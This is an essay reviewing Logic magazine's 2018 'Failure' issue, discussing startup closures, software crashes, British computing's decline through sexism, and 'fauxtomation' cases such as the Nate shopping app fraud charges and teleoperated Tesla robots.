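# Logic Magazine's "Failure" issue (2018)

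## The magazine, the issue and its argument about failure

Logic is a small print magazine about technology that its editors started in San Francisco around the time of the 2016 American presidential election. Its fifth issue, *Failure*, came out on 1 August 2018. The essays and interviews deal with companies that closed, software that crashed and drains that moved a city's floods from one district to another. Several writers distrust the way the technology industry talks about failure as a step towards success.

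Four Harvard graduates edited the magazine. According to Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions about the Tech Industry*, Ben Tarnoff, Christa Hartsock and Jim Fingal had worked in technology, and Moira Weigel was finishing a doctorate in comparative literature and film at Yale. The Stanford Daily's *Be shameless* (2021) adds a fifth founder, the art director Xiaowei Wang. The editors kept their day jobs and paid for the first issue from their savings. They printed 500 copies, and more than 60 per cent of the expenses went to writers. By 2018 the publisher was the Logic Foundation, a California nonprofit whose stated purpose was to promote education about technology.

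The editors objected to promotional journalism. They wrote in their founding manifesto that "most tech writing is shallow and pointless," but excused the reporters, who were overworked and relied on charming anecdotes about company founders supplied by publicity departments. Weigel told Leonard, in *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement*, that the editors saw a gap "somewhere between TechCrunch and Jonathan Franzen," that is, between a startup news site and a novelist known for scolding the internet. They wrote for academics, activists, journalists, artists and rank-and-file technology workers. Weigel also said that the magazine had no line to push, only a common set of questions. That claim is slightly overstated, since three of the four short essays on software and the internet in *Failure* blame corporate ownership for the problems they describe, and Logic's editorial for its third issue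 had already argued that the outcomes of technology depend on who owns the machines and how they are engineered. The magazine later relaunched as Logic(s), which appears in print twice a year; Logic's online store lists issues up to the twenty-third.

The print edition of *Failure* contains an editorial, four features, four interviews, seven short pieces and one visual project, a "Museum of Failed Startups" by Gaia Scagnetti and Sha Hwang. In the features, Adrian Daub writes about the closing of startups (young companies built to grow fast, usually on investors' money), Mar Hicks about British computing, Astra Taylor about automation that depends on hidden workers, and Dean Chahim about Mexico City's drains. Among the short pieces, Bermet Zhumakadyr kyzy writes about a voter database in Kyrgyzstan, Ashley Shew about technology and disabled people, and Nick Serpe about the rhetoric and reality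 of venture capital. The other four short pieces and three of the interviews concern software and the internet. In the fourth interview, an anonymous engineer describes a career of failing "up, down, and sideways".

### Failing better

The editorial, "Project Runway", is subtitled "How to build a better failure". The editors introduce the issue by claiming that technology fails people and people fail technology. Machines malfunction or fall short of what their buyers expected. Software also requires things that nobody could do, and then the user appears to be at fault. The editors also make the larger claim that technical and financial successes "breed social and ecological failures", so that one group's win is another's loss.

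This idea is useful, but almost every technology harms somebody, so a writer who counts every harm as a failure can call almost any technology a failure. The claim is meaningful only when an author can name the people who lose and show how the success itself caused their loss.

The editors' subtitle is close to a Silicon Valley commonplace, "failing better", the view that failure is a useful step towards success. The phrase comes from Samuel Beckett's late prose work *Worstward Ho*: "Try again. Fail again. Fail better." Real Life's *Failed States* describes how the line became a business motto, which the entrepreneur Richard Branson quotes to explain his approach. It also describes how FailCon, a conference devoted to founders' stories of failure, began in 2009. In these stories, the first company collapses, the founder lives on instant noodles for some months, and the experience proves the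 founder's grit.

The motto reflects the arithmetic of venture capital, in which investors put money into many young companies and expect a few large successes to pay for the losses. Suppose a fund puts equal sums into ten companies. If nine become worthless and the tenth returns thirty times its stake, the fund has tripled its money. Fortune's *Why Startups Die Slow Deaths* (2016) explains that one blockbuster per fund is enough, so failure is part of the plan, and a company that struggles on is more of a nuisance to its investors than one that fails quickly. Evans reports in *In praise of failure* that in funds that returned three to five times their investors' money, the deals that did better than tenfold together returned 26.7 times the money put into them. In funds that did better than fivefold, such deals together returned 64.3 times.

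Evans is defending the industry, but the reasoning holds for a fund, which can spread its risk across dozens of companies. Employees usually have only one company to rely on, as do the towns and customers that have come to depend on it. The fund's accounts don't include their losses. Daub starts his essay from this imbalance, observing that failure means opposite things depending on who fails.

### Code that breaks in use

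Markowitz (2018), a programmer who once took down the dating site OkCupid, is the contributor most sympathetic to the Silicon Valley view. *The Servers Are Burning* describes working there when eight engineers maintained all the code. They wrote few automated tests. A test can only catch an error its author has thought of, and the chief executive considered testing frameworks somewhat academic. Instead, the engineers released each change to a small share of users, watched the statistics, and reversed the change if something broke.

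About four months into the job, Markowitz added a minor feature for staff, tested it without trouble on a fraction of the traffic, released it to the whole site and went for a snack. The site slowed drastically and then stopped responding. The new function had requested data that did not exist in the database. The resulting error should have halted the program, but older underlying code contained an instruction that amounted to "if the database throws an error, do nothing". The program kept running and used more and more memory, until almost everything else on the servers ran short. Colleagues were rebuilding until nine in the evening.

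Markowitz concludes more generally that modern software is a stack of modules written by many people, often in different organisations, and that the taller the stack, the harder it is to foresee how the parts will interact. Preventing every bug is almost certainly impossible, so a developer has to be as good at handling emergencies as at writing code. Markowitz thinks accepting some bugs is sensible for many businesses, since OkCupid might never have existed if its engineers had insisted on perfection.

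The essay's other main example, the Equifax breach, fits this argument less well. In 2017 thieves took the private information of 147.9 million Americans from the credit bureau through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software on which the company had built its own systems. Complexity can explain why the flaw had gone unnoticed since 2008, but it less easily explains why Equifax took two months to install the repair after Apache released it. Equifax executives testified that the employee responsible for reporting the need for the patch did not do so, and that a script meant to detect the vulnerability failed. Markowitz concedes that the breach may have been preventable, and he exempts self-driving cars, sensitive data and the internet's backbone from the tolerance he extends to a dating site, although a dating site also holds sensitive data. The OkCupid crash disrupted one afternoon for its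 users, who spent it making jokes on Twitter, whereas most of the people in Equifax's files had never chosen to deal with the company. Doctorow (2026), in *Code is a liability (not an asset)*, has since applied a similar worry to AI-written code, arguing that a machine that produces ten thousand times as much code produces ten thousand times the liabilities.

### A system that works as intended

Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, believes Facebook could do harm without malfunctioning. His interview in the issue is titled "The Problem with Facebook is Facebook", which is also how he summed up his book *Antisocial Media*, according to Harvard Law School's *The politics of Facebook and what to do about it*. Extracts from the magazine on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, include a passage that is almost certainly his. The speaker wants to turn attention from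 Russian interference in the American election to the lives of people in India, Cambodia, Turkey and Brazil. He argues that politicians such as Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines learned from Narendra Modi's 2014 campaign in India that Facebook was a powerful tool for propaganda.

On this account the design is at fault, because Modi's campaign used the product much as its makers intended. Vaidhyanathan took a similar position a few days after the issue appeared, in an interview that Farrell (2018) published as *It's no accident that Facebook is so addictive*. But the Indian case alone cannot support the whole argument, because Modi had long used social media by 2014, and a skilled politician's success does not show how much the platform added.

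Vaidhyanathan and Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who helped create virtual reality, both think social media is harmful, but they disagree about what users should do. In an interview that e-flux excerpted, Vaidhyanathan opposes a mass departure from Facebook, arguing that people who leave give up their stake in the company's conduct. He wants them to stay and organise to shrink Facebook into a place for sharing news and pictures with family and friends. His plan depends on users having some leverage over a company they do not own. Lanier had just published *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now*. The economist Glen Weyl interviews him for the issue about how to live with technology, under the subtitle "What is a human being?"

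### Who owns the place where people complain

Muller (2018) writes in *RadioShack Sucks* that users once had that leverage because they owned the websites. "Gripe sites", often with addresses that joined a company's name to "sucks" or "blows", let customers and workers abuse a company anonymously. Around 7,800 such .com addresses existed in 2004. Employees were the most active group, and their forum was the busiest on the Walmart site, with threads on wages and unions. A former franchisee of the electronics chain RadioShack ran RadioShackSucks.com after a dispute with the company. When store managers sued RadioShack for unpaid overtime in 2004, the site helped bring 3,300 current and former employees into the case, as both the company and the employees' lawyers recognised.

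Companies responded with threatening letters and then sued for libel, trademark violation or cybersquatting (registering a name in bad faith to exploit someone else's brand), but they often lost. The Austin Chronicle (2005) also reported, in a story about a dispute over ClearChannelSucks.net, that courts had generally supported such sites. Muller argues that companies then turned to ICANN, the nonprofit that oversees the internet's address system. Its Trademark Clearinghouse warns people who try to register a name that contains a listed trademark, and alerts the trademark's owner. Meanwhile, people took their complaints to Facebook, Twitter and Yelp, which make money from every grievance.

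The second half of this explanation is stronger than the first. Muller writes that the Clearinghouse "broadly prevented" outsiders from taking trademarked names when the .sucks ending opened in 2015, but also that ICANN does not block such registrations entirely. Critics had also left many similar names unclaimed years earlier. TheDomains' *WSJ Looks at Domains Used for Gripe Sites* (2008) reports a survey by the consultancy FairWinds Partners, in which 35 per cent of companies owned their brand's "sucks.com" address and another 45 per cent of those addresses were free for anyone to register. Corporate obstruction cannot explain why no critic had taken the free ones. Convenience was probably a bigger factor, since a Facebook post takes a minute and needs no lawyer.

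*Freedom Isn't Free* (Liu, 2018) finds the same enclosure in open source software, which most programmers regard as a triumph. The free software movement of the 1980s, whose best-known advocate was Richard Stallman, rejected the idea that anyone should own software. Its successor, "open source", kept the practice of publishing code for others to use and improve but dropped the objection to property. Companies that had suspected the original movement of communism adopted the new version enthusiastically, and much of the internet's infrastructure now runs on it. Liu considers this success a failure of the free software movement, and argues that the founders made it possible by trying to change how individual hackers behaved without explaining why an economy built on property would resist them.

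Liu's remedy starts from the problem of how programmers would make a living if nobody could sell code. Volunteering favours people who already have money. Liu concludes that information can be free only when housing, transport and food are free public services, so the campaign for free software must join a campaign against markets in general. The argument is consistent, but one step is doubtful. Liu says that open source proves property unnecessary for innovation, yet the essay also describes corporations sponsoring the projects and paying the developers. A commons partly funded by the profits of proprietary business does not show what would happen without those profits. Mitchell (2020), in *Programmer Power*, doubts that there was much radicalism to recover. He argues that when free and open source programmers say "freedom", they mean their own power.

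In *The People's Utility*, the historian Devin Kennedy looks for a public alternative in computing's past. The piece begins with Bill Gates, who in 1995 preferred to picture the internet as a market rather than a highway, because highways suggest governments. Kennedy proposes a utility instead, with platforms and internet providers run like water or electricity, outside the market and under democratic control. The idea is older than the internet. In the 1960s, "time-sharing" let many users at separate terminals work on one room-sized computer, and firms could buy computing by the hour instead of renting a machine from IBM for $300,000 a year. In 1964, Martin Greenberger of MIT called for a national, publicly regulated version to serve banks and industry. In 1973, a San Francisco commune used a surplus mainframe to run Community Memory, a public bulletin board that anyone could use from a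 terminal in a Berkeley record shop. People arranged carpools, advertised gigs and posted poems on it. Cheap microprocessors soon made the privately owned personal computer look like the only possible future.

Kennedy's history shows that people have run computing on other terms. It is a weaker guide to doing so now, because "utility" covers commercial time-sharing, Greenberger's regulated infrastructure and a free service on a second-hand machine, and these put very different people in charge. *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* questions whether a true computer utility has ever existed. *The Network Utility (2011)*, a law article, objects more directly. It recounts that the American telecommunications regulator chose in the 1960s to keep data processing separate from the regulated telephone business, and it treats the industry's spectacular growth since then as proof that the decision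 was wise. That growth is a weak answer to Kennedy, who objects to what the industry became, but anyone who wants a utility still has to explain how regulation would have affected it.

Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard scholar of internet law, discusses "the many failures of the modern internet" in his interview, whose title recalls his book *The Future of the Internet* (2008). In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), he expresses interest in online gatherings with "a sense of shared ownership rather than a corporate patron", which is close to what Muller misses in the gripe site. Tarnoff later wrote a book on the subject, *Internet for the People*. The Nation's review of it, *Who Owns the Internet?*, cites a 2020 poll in which 77 per cent of respondents thought the big technology firms had too much power, and says solutions have been harder to find.

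One reason is that critics of the companies disagree about whether data should be property. According to TechCentral.ie's *Jaron Lanier*, Lanier holds that data comes from people and their work, and that they might be paid for it if this were acknowledged. Liu would take information off the market altogether. Both object that a few firms grow rich on what other people make, but Lanier's scheme needs records of who contributed what and a price for each contribution, which is the kind of ownership Liu wants to abolish.

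## Who is allowed to fail: startups and British computing

Sherwood Partners closes startups that have run out of money. *The Undertakers of Silicon Valley* (Daub, 2018) describes its business as "always booming". The partners, Martin Pichinson and Michael Maidy, are about seventy, more than twice the age of many founders they deal with. Over almost thirty years they have wound down about a thousand companies, including Kozmo.com, which promised in 2001 to deliver a Starbucks coffee in under an hour. They are gentle about their clients, saying "They didn't fail, they just didn't come in first." Founders avoid them for as long as possible, since a call to Sherwood is a sign of trouble.

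### How a startup closes

Sherwood specialises in the "assignment for the benefit of creditors", an alternative to bankruptcy that Pichinson calls "a private funeral". An insolvent company signs over everything it owns to an outsider, the assignee, who must use it to repay the people the company owes. Creditors submit their claims while the assignee looks for buyers for the equipment, stock, software and patents. The assignee then pays people in a fixed order: lenders with a claim on particular assets, workers owed wages (up to a limit), ordinary suppliers, and finally shareholders. In California this usually happens without a judge, so it is quicker and more discreet than bankruptcy. When the smartwatch maker Pebble failed, its remaining property went to Pebble Tech, LLC, a new company set up only to hold and distribute it, with Maidy as chief executive.

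The order of payment matters to employees because many accept low salaries in exchange for shares. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before holders of ordinary shares, including employees, get anything. Suppose investors put $12 million into a company and $8 million remains after it pays its debts. The investors take all of it and lose a third of their money, while an engineer who accepted a lower salary for four years in exchange for 1 per cent of the company gets nothing for her shares.

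Patents can outlast everything else. Sherwood keeps a large database of patents it has taken over, and its sister company, Agency IP, looks for businesses that could use them. Pichinson believes Sherwood makes money from more patents than anyone else in the world. Daub agrees, though he gives no figures. A lawyer who advises young founders tells them to publish their intellectual property as open source instead, so that other people, and later the founders themselves, can use it. If the company is already insolvent, though, this can hurt suppliers and other creditors, because the assignee can't pay them by selling what the company has given away.

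### Why investors forgive founders

Daub found that investors' calm about failure was sincere, though he had expected a pose. One venture capitalist explained it as "the repeat business effect". A 24-year-old who has just run a company into the ground has time to start several more, and any of them could make everybody rich. An investor who quarrels with him over the first company may miss the chance to invest in one that succeeds. Also, much of the money comes from pension funds and hedge funds, whose managers can absorb a single loss.

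This is a more cynical explanation than "failing better", because it holds even if the founder has learned nothing. The best-known study of the question, *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010) by Paul Gompers and three co-authors, suggests that founders learn rather little. It compared founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before did so again about 30 per cent of the time. First-time founders succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and founders who had failed before did only a percentage point or two better. Even that small advantage may be due to selection, since investors presumably fund the more promising of the people who failed.

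These numbers support Daub's investors more than they support the motto. A founder who has failed is about as good a bet as a beginner, so backing him again is reasonable, but the numbers give no reason to prefer him to a beginner who lacks his contacts. Some investors still hold the stronger view. Sean Jacobsohn, a partner at the venture firm Norwest, collects items from commercial failures, such as a Juicero juice machine, in what he calls the Failure Museum. Axios' *Corporate failure has its own "museum"* (2024) reports that he firmly believes "failure is healthy", despite some recent research to the contrary.

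*Failure* includes a museum, a visual project by Scagnetti and Hwang. Its premise, according to Logic, is that failure is the purest way to study startups as a culture. That seems partly right, because a successful company has the means to have its history rewritten. But a museum of products is worse at showing what happened to the people who made them, who interest Daub most.

Many of them lose out even when the company finds a buyer. In an "acqui-hire", a larger firm buys a startup mainly to employ a few of its staff, rather than for its product. Daub writes that Google will not acqui-hire the receptionist, or even the publicity person. Contractors get nothing either, nor do people the company dismissed shortly before their shares became theirs to keep. The buyer has already decided how much to spend, so the others get a share only if the chosen few speak up for them. Someone whose company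 disappeared into Google called this "one big prisoner's dilemma". That comparison understates the unfairness, because in a prisoner's dilemma all the players end up worse off when each looks after himself. Here the engineers with job offers do well, and the colleagues they leave behind have no say in the outcome.

Daub adds that men "usually fail better", because the people who get carried along tend to be the founders' friends from university. He gives no numbers, but the claim follows if most founders are men who hire or protect people they already know.

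The losers rarely go to court. Daub's lawyer says that "nobody wants to be blackballed", and an angel investor (someone who puts personal money into very young companies) says even a failed venture should help the founder's story. Employees learn to tell a similar story, because saying "I learned a lot" helps them get the next job and accusing the founders of cheating them does not. The lawyer speaks anonymously, as does the engineer in the issue's fourth interview. Money is probably another reason employees don't sue, since a company that has run out of it is hardly worth suing, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than one employee's shares were ever worth.

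### Uber, Theranos and the double standard

Daub argues that failure is always temporary for the technology industry but terminal for everyone else. Commentators describe taxi companies' losses as creative destruction and Uber's far larger losses as vision.

Losses at a growing company may buy customers who will be profitable later, while losses at a shrinking one usually do not, which is a respectable reason to treat the two differently. Uber's investors knowingly funded its losses on that basis, and in 2023 the company made its first annual operating profit since going public. But this answers only part of the complaint. For years Uber could charge less than a ride cost because investors covered the difference. A well-run taxi firm with no such backers could still go under, so its closure doesn't prove that it deserved to close. People apply a double standard when they treat access to capital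 as merit.

Daub overstates his case about Theranos, the blood-testing company whose technology did not work as its executives had promised. He writes that people in Silicon Valley can lie on behalf of such a company "without any taint whatsoever". In June 2018, some weeks before the issue came out, a federal grand jury indicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its former president, Ramesh Balwani. Juries convicted both of fraud in 2022, and the judge sentenced Holmes to more than eleven years in prison and Balwani to almost thirteen. Daub may have been thinking of less senior people, and prosecutors charged nobody else. Still, the industry's tolerance does not extend to defrauding investors. Holmes's jury convicted her on charges concerning investors and acquitted her on those concerning patients, although Balwani's jury convicted him on both.

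Daub has since become harsher. An excerpt from his 2026 book *What Tech Calls Governing*, included in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires*, reviews the industry's promises during the Covid pandemic. Elon Musk promised ventilators to Californian hospitals but sent devices for treating sleep apnea. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that every Western institution had been unprepared, and seemed to Daub to exempt his own industry. This is better evidence of a double standard than the taxi firms are, because the same people were judging public failures and their own at the same time.

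### What venture capital promises the public

Nick Serpe doubts that the public gains from the companies that survive, even if investors can spread the losses from those that fail. His essay "Nothing Ventured", which a blog reprinted under the heading *Silicon Valley wants to revitalize the Rust Belt with venture capital* (2019), opens with the "Comeback Cities Tour" of March 2018. Two Democratic congressmen, Ro Khanna and Tim Ryan, took a group of venture investors, including J. D. Vance, later the American vice-president, through Ohio, Michigan and Indiana. The tour produced a couple of hundred thousand dollars for local businesses, while venture capitalists were investing billions a year in California, New York and Massachusetts.

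Serpe sees the tour as a kind of advertising that dates back to the 1940s. American bankers feared then that voters had come to like wartime planning, so they held up venture capital as proof that private wealth served society, though hardly any venture capital existed. Georges Doriot, who founded American Research & Development in 1946, had learned his trade buying goods for the US Army. Federal programmes later matched private venture money, and military contracts paid for much of the advanced technology.

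His strongest evidence concerns tax. In 1978 venture lobbyists helped persuade Congress to cut the tax on capital gains, arguing that investors would then put more money into new companies. In 1979 the government let pension funds and similar institutions put some of their money into riskier venture funds. The industry then grew from fewer than twenty firms through most of the 1970s to more than a hundred in 1983. But within a few years most of the new money came from pension funds, foundations and university endowments, which paid no tax on their gains, so a lower rate made no difference to them. The cut may have encouraged some founders and private investors, but the change in pension rules better explains the boom.

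The same fact weakens Serpe's larger claim, that the benefits flow "primarily to rich investors". If pension funds supplied much of the money, some of the returns went to retired teachers and factory workers. To settle this, he would need to show how much the fund managers kept in fees and how much reached the pensioners. His argument about the Midwest, where the sums were tiny, is stronger.

### How Britain lost its lead in computing

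Silicon Valley founders can fail at their jobs and keep their careers. The historian Mar Hicks begins with a woman whose career suffered even though she did her job well. In 1959 she spent the year programming, operating and testing all the machines in a major British government computing centre, while training two young men who had no technical skills. At the end of the year the men became managers and she became an assistant under them.

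Hicks's essay "How To Kill Your Tech Industry" (reprinted in Donestech's *Libro de Marie Hicks*) uses her case to explain a national decline. In 1944 Britain led the world in electronic computing. Its codebreaking machines at Bletchley Park were being used to prepare for D-Day while the best American equivalents were still in testing. Hicks argues that the British computer industry was all but dead by the mid-1970s, and that sexism was a major cause.

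The argument starts with pay. Calculation was women's work before electronic computers, and managers thought it dull and close to factory labour. Women kept doing it when the machines arrived, and IBM's British branch measured the work of building computers in "girl hours", which cost less than "man hours". In 1946 the Civil Service stopped requiring women to resign when they married. It then put the women who did computing into separate "machine grades", which a review of Hicks's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) calls a deliberate effort to limit their pay and promotion.

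Hicks's later book chapter, *Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, explains how these grades survived a reform meant to end unequal pay. From 1955 the government phased in equal pay, but only where men and women held the same job title. Almost no men worked in the machine grades, so the Treasury reasoned that the women's wage had become the market rate, and these grades became known as the "excluded grades". Two cases from the late 1950s show how little pay had to do with skill. A civil servant who came out at work as a trans man got an immediate raise. Managers advised a trans woman to hide or delay her transition so that her pay would not fall.

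In the 1960s ministers and senior officials realised that computers would give power to whoever ran them. They wanted future managers in charge, and thought it improper for women to manage men. The government therefore created a new class of computing jobs and barred women in the old machine grades from applying. It lowered the technical requirements to attract young men, but the men didn't want to be stuck in what they considered a backwater. Most of the men it trained left within a year for better jobs outside computing. Women left in their twenties, because they could expect no promotion after about thirty and because employers and families expected them to leave when they married. A photograph from 1965 shows Anne Davis, a programmer with skills British employers were desperate for, at her "retirement party" in a dress made of punched tape.

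Stephanie Shirley's career is good evidence that the shortage was self-inflicted. Shirley, who came to England as a child refugee from the Nazis, worked at the government research station that had built the Bletchley machines. Men on the promotions board resigned rather than consider her for promotion. In 1962 she founded Freelance Programmers and hired women who had left the industry to marry or have children. They wrote most of their code on paper at home, so they needed little more than a telephone. Shirley won more business after she began signing her letters "Steve". One of her programmers, Ann Moffatt, led the team that programmed Concorde's flight recorder and later managed more than 300 home-based programmers. The government and large companies paid Shirley for skills they had refused to employ directly.

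Hicks connects the shortage to the fate of the manufacturers. Since officials could not find enough suitable men, they looked for machines that needed fewer people, which meant very large mainframes under central control. To get these mainframes built, the government pushed the biggest remaining British computer companies to merge into International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968. The mainframes were ready in the mid-1970s, when customers were turning to smaller systems. The government no longer wanted the mainframes and withdrew its promised support.

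This last step is the weakest. Hicks describes how a strike by women who punched data for the new value added tax brought the system to a halt, and immediately adds that officials "decided to approach the problem from a different angle". But Britain introduced the tax in 1973, five years after the merger that created ICL, so the strike cannot have led to the merger. It does show how much the government depended on these women. The mainframe was also not declining in quite the way Hicks suggests, since IBM made enormous profits from mainframes throughout the 1970s. ICL itself lasted much longer than "all but dead" implies. It was still a large supplier when the Japanese company Fujitsu took control of it in 1990.

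Other historians have put more weight on size and money. Martin Campbell-Kelly's history of the company, *ICL* (1989), treats the merger largely as an attempt to build a British firm big enough to compete with IBM. Kenneth Flamm's *Creating the Computer* (1988) emphasises how much the American government, above all the military, spent on early computer research. Serpe makes a similar point in the same issue of Logic, quoting the historian Stuart Leslie, who called the American state the "Biggest 'Angel' of them all". British manufacturers had a smaller home market and a government with less money to spend, and keeping every trained woman would not have changed either.

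Soon after the essay came out, a commenter in a MetaFilter discussion, *Rampant sexism killed the British computer industry* (2018), raised another difficulty. The commenter accepted that Britain would have done far better with the women it drove out, but objected that "the US was no better on this front". If both countries discriminated and only one industry collapsed, discrimination alone cannot explain the difference. Illinois Tech Magazine's *The Fall of a Technology Empire* reports Hicks's answer that Britain's far smaller labour force gave it less protection from its own bad decisions.

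The answer is incomplete, because a smaller country also has fewer payrolls to process and needs fewer programmers. It works if some jobs take the same number of people everywhere. Writing the basic software for a new range of computers is one such job, since a British company needed roughly as many good programmers for it as an American one did. On that reading, sexism did real damage because Britain was small, and Hicks and the historians of IBM's dominance are describing parts of the same problem. France would be a better test than the United States because it was about the same size as Britain and its government also created a national computer company in the 1960s. That company also struggled against IBM, and it merged with an American-controlled firm in the 1970s. If French employers kept their women programmers and the industry failed anyway, Hicks's explanation would look much weaker.

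## Automation that depends on hidden workers

The British civil service paid little for computing as long as women did it. Astra Taylor, a writer and documentary filmmaker, thinks something similar happens when a company announces that a machine has replaced people. Often people are still doing the work, for less money or none, and the announcement makes them harder to see. In *The Automation Charade*, Taylor (2018) proposed the word "fauxtomation" for systems that companies present as automatic but that depend on hidden human work.

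The essay makes three independent claims: that much "automation" moves work to low-paid or unpaid people, that hiding this work makes machines look more capable than they are, and that the threat of replacement helps employers discipline workers, whether or not the machine exists.

### Taylor's argument

Taylor begins by saying that bosses have always threatened to replace workers with someone who would do the job for less, and can now threaten to replace them with a machine that would do it for nothing. In 2013, American fast-food workers went on strike for $15 an hour in a campaign called Fight for 15. The Employment Policies Institute, a conservative think tank, bought a full-page ad in the Wall Street Journal to tell the strikers they were really fighting technology, because restaurants would automate if they had to pay that wage. A few years later Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of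 McDonald's, wrote for Forbes that this had come true, since the company was installing touchscreen kiosks nationwide.

Taylor watched the company's video of the kiosks and noticed how little of the scene was automatic. Customers did the cashier's job without pay by entering their own orders, while employees hovered nearby and carried meals to the tables.

She uses the history of housework to explain why so few people notice. The socialist feminists she draws on argued that capitalism depends partly on work that is unpaid and treated as if it were not work. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983) showed that electric irons and vacuum cleaners raised standards of cleanliness. Women spent the time they saved on one chore doing others, increasingly alone.

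Content moderation is paid work, but it is just as easy to overlook. Users who saw a clean feed credited an algorithm. Taylor describes people who look at beheadings and animal torture all day so that nobody else has to. Hundreds of thousands did this in 2018, many of them in the Philippines and India, where wages are comparatively low. Adrian Chen, who co-directed a documentary about them, says they outnumbered the official employees of Facebook or Google.

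Taylor accepts that some automation is real. Digital photography decimated Kodak, she says, and cash machines made countless bank tellers obsolete, in a passage that e-flux's *The Rise of the Robots Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* reprints. She objects to the phrase "robots are taking our jobs" because it leaves out the owners who choose to buy the robots. Her demands include guaranteed jobs or a shorter working week, collective ownership of the robots, and a basic income under the slogan "Wages for All Work".

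Two of Taylor's historical examples are less clear-cut than she suggests. She concedes more than she needed to about cash machines. James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) showed that they did not reduce the number of American bank tellers for decades, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Appliances did not free women from housework quickly, but Taylor claims too much when she writes that women's workloads multiplied. Valerie Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009) estimated that women of working age did about six hours less a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve hours less by 2005, while men's hours rose by thirteen.

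Astra Taylor's term "fauxtomation" also covers two different things. Content moderators are hidden from users. Customers at a kiosk know they are doing the work themselves, so the only deception is in calling it automation.

### Nate's automation rate

If American prosecutors are right, the shopping app Nate is the clearest later case of hidden workers. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018. A user who found a pair of trainers on any shop's website could press one button, and the app would select the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that the company's AI did this "without human intervention", except in a few "edge cases".

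In April 2025 a federal indictment charged Saniger with fraud. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, known as "purchasing assistants", placed the orders by hand. Morris (2025), in *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app*, adds that others worked in Romania. Saniger had bought AI technology from another firm and hired data scientists to improve it, but the technology never completed purchases consistently. Prosecutors say he restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the rate was a trade secret. In autumn 2021, with the holiday rush approaching, he had engineers write bots to handle some of the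 orders, although he had previously assured people that Nate didn't use "dumb bots".

Saniger raised more than $40 million. When the cash ran out in early 2023, he began selling the company's assets, and investors suffered "near total losses", according to the indictment quoted in Medley's *AI shopping app allegedly used humans, founder charged with fraud* (2025). He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of twenty years. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and a $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued him separately but had not managed to serve him there by late December, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). No court had ruled on the facts by then, so the figure of zero is an allegation.

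The motive is easy to understand, because investors will pay far more for a software company than for a call centre, which needs roughly twice as many people to take twice as many orders. Venture investors readily forgive losses, but here they say they were wrong about what they had bought. The law treats them as the victims, while the purchasing assistants appear in the case only as evidence, which is close to what Taylor would have predicted. The Nate case doesn't support her claim about discipline, however, because nothing in the charges suggests that Saniger used the AI to frighten the contractors, who were in a good position to know that it didn't work.

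The kind of product Nate's investors funded did arrive some years later, from another company. OpenAI now sells personal agents called Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that they can browse the web and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

### A robot's operator and a car's adviser

At a Tesla event in October 2024, several of the company's humanoid Optimus robots served cocktails and mingled with guests. Vora and Atanasoski (2026), in *AI's AURA*, see the evening as a performance of an old industrial dream of automated labour. Within days, news organisations reported that the robots walked by themselves but that Tesla staff remotely controlled much of the rest, including conversations. One robot had told a guest that a human was assisting it. A robot can be useful to its maker before it can do much work. Pendergrast (2022), in *Performing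 Automation*, points to research on robots' value as social signals, including a study entitled *In Storage, Yet on Display*.

Waymo's driverless taxis also use human workers, but in a different role. When a situation is confusing, such as roadworks with unclear lanes, the car can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, but the software keeps driving and may reject the advice. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants, roughly half of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars.

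The two arrangements differ in what would happen if the human workers went home. Most of the conversation at the Tesla party would have stopped at once, while most of Waymo's cars would keep driving until they met something they couldn't resolve. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 came close to testing this. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation, and so many requests arrived at the same time that the human assistants fell behind. Cars sat in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. The cars need human help only occasionally, but the service can't run without it when many need it at once.

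Calling this fauxtomation would stretch the word too far, although Waymo does use some human labor of the kind Taylor describes. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that the company had paid delivery couriers in Atlanta to shut car doors that passengers had left open.

### Where the work goes

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the claim that automation moves work to people with less money and power. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, adopt Taylor's word and describe the "robot wranglers" who steer supposedly autonomous machines or hurry after them to make repairs. Riek, who builds robots, reports that everybody in the field knows about this but rarely discusses it. In one automated recycling plant, the AI makes mistakes when rain wets the bags, and workers have to compensate. At supermarket self-checkouts, customers do the scanning while an employee runs from till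 to till entering override codes.

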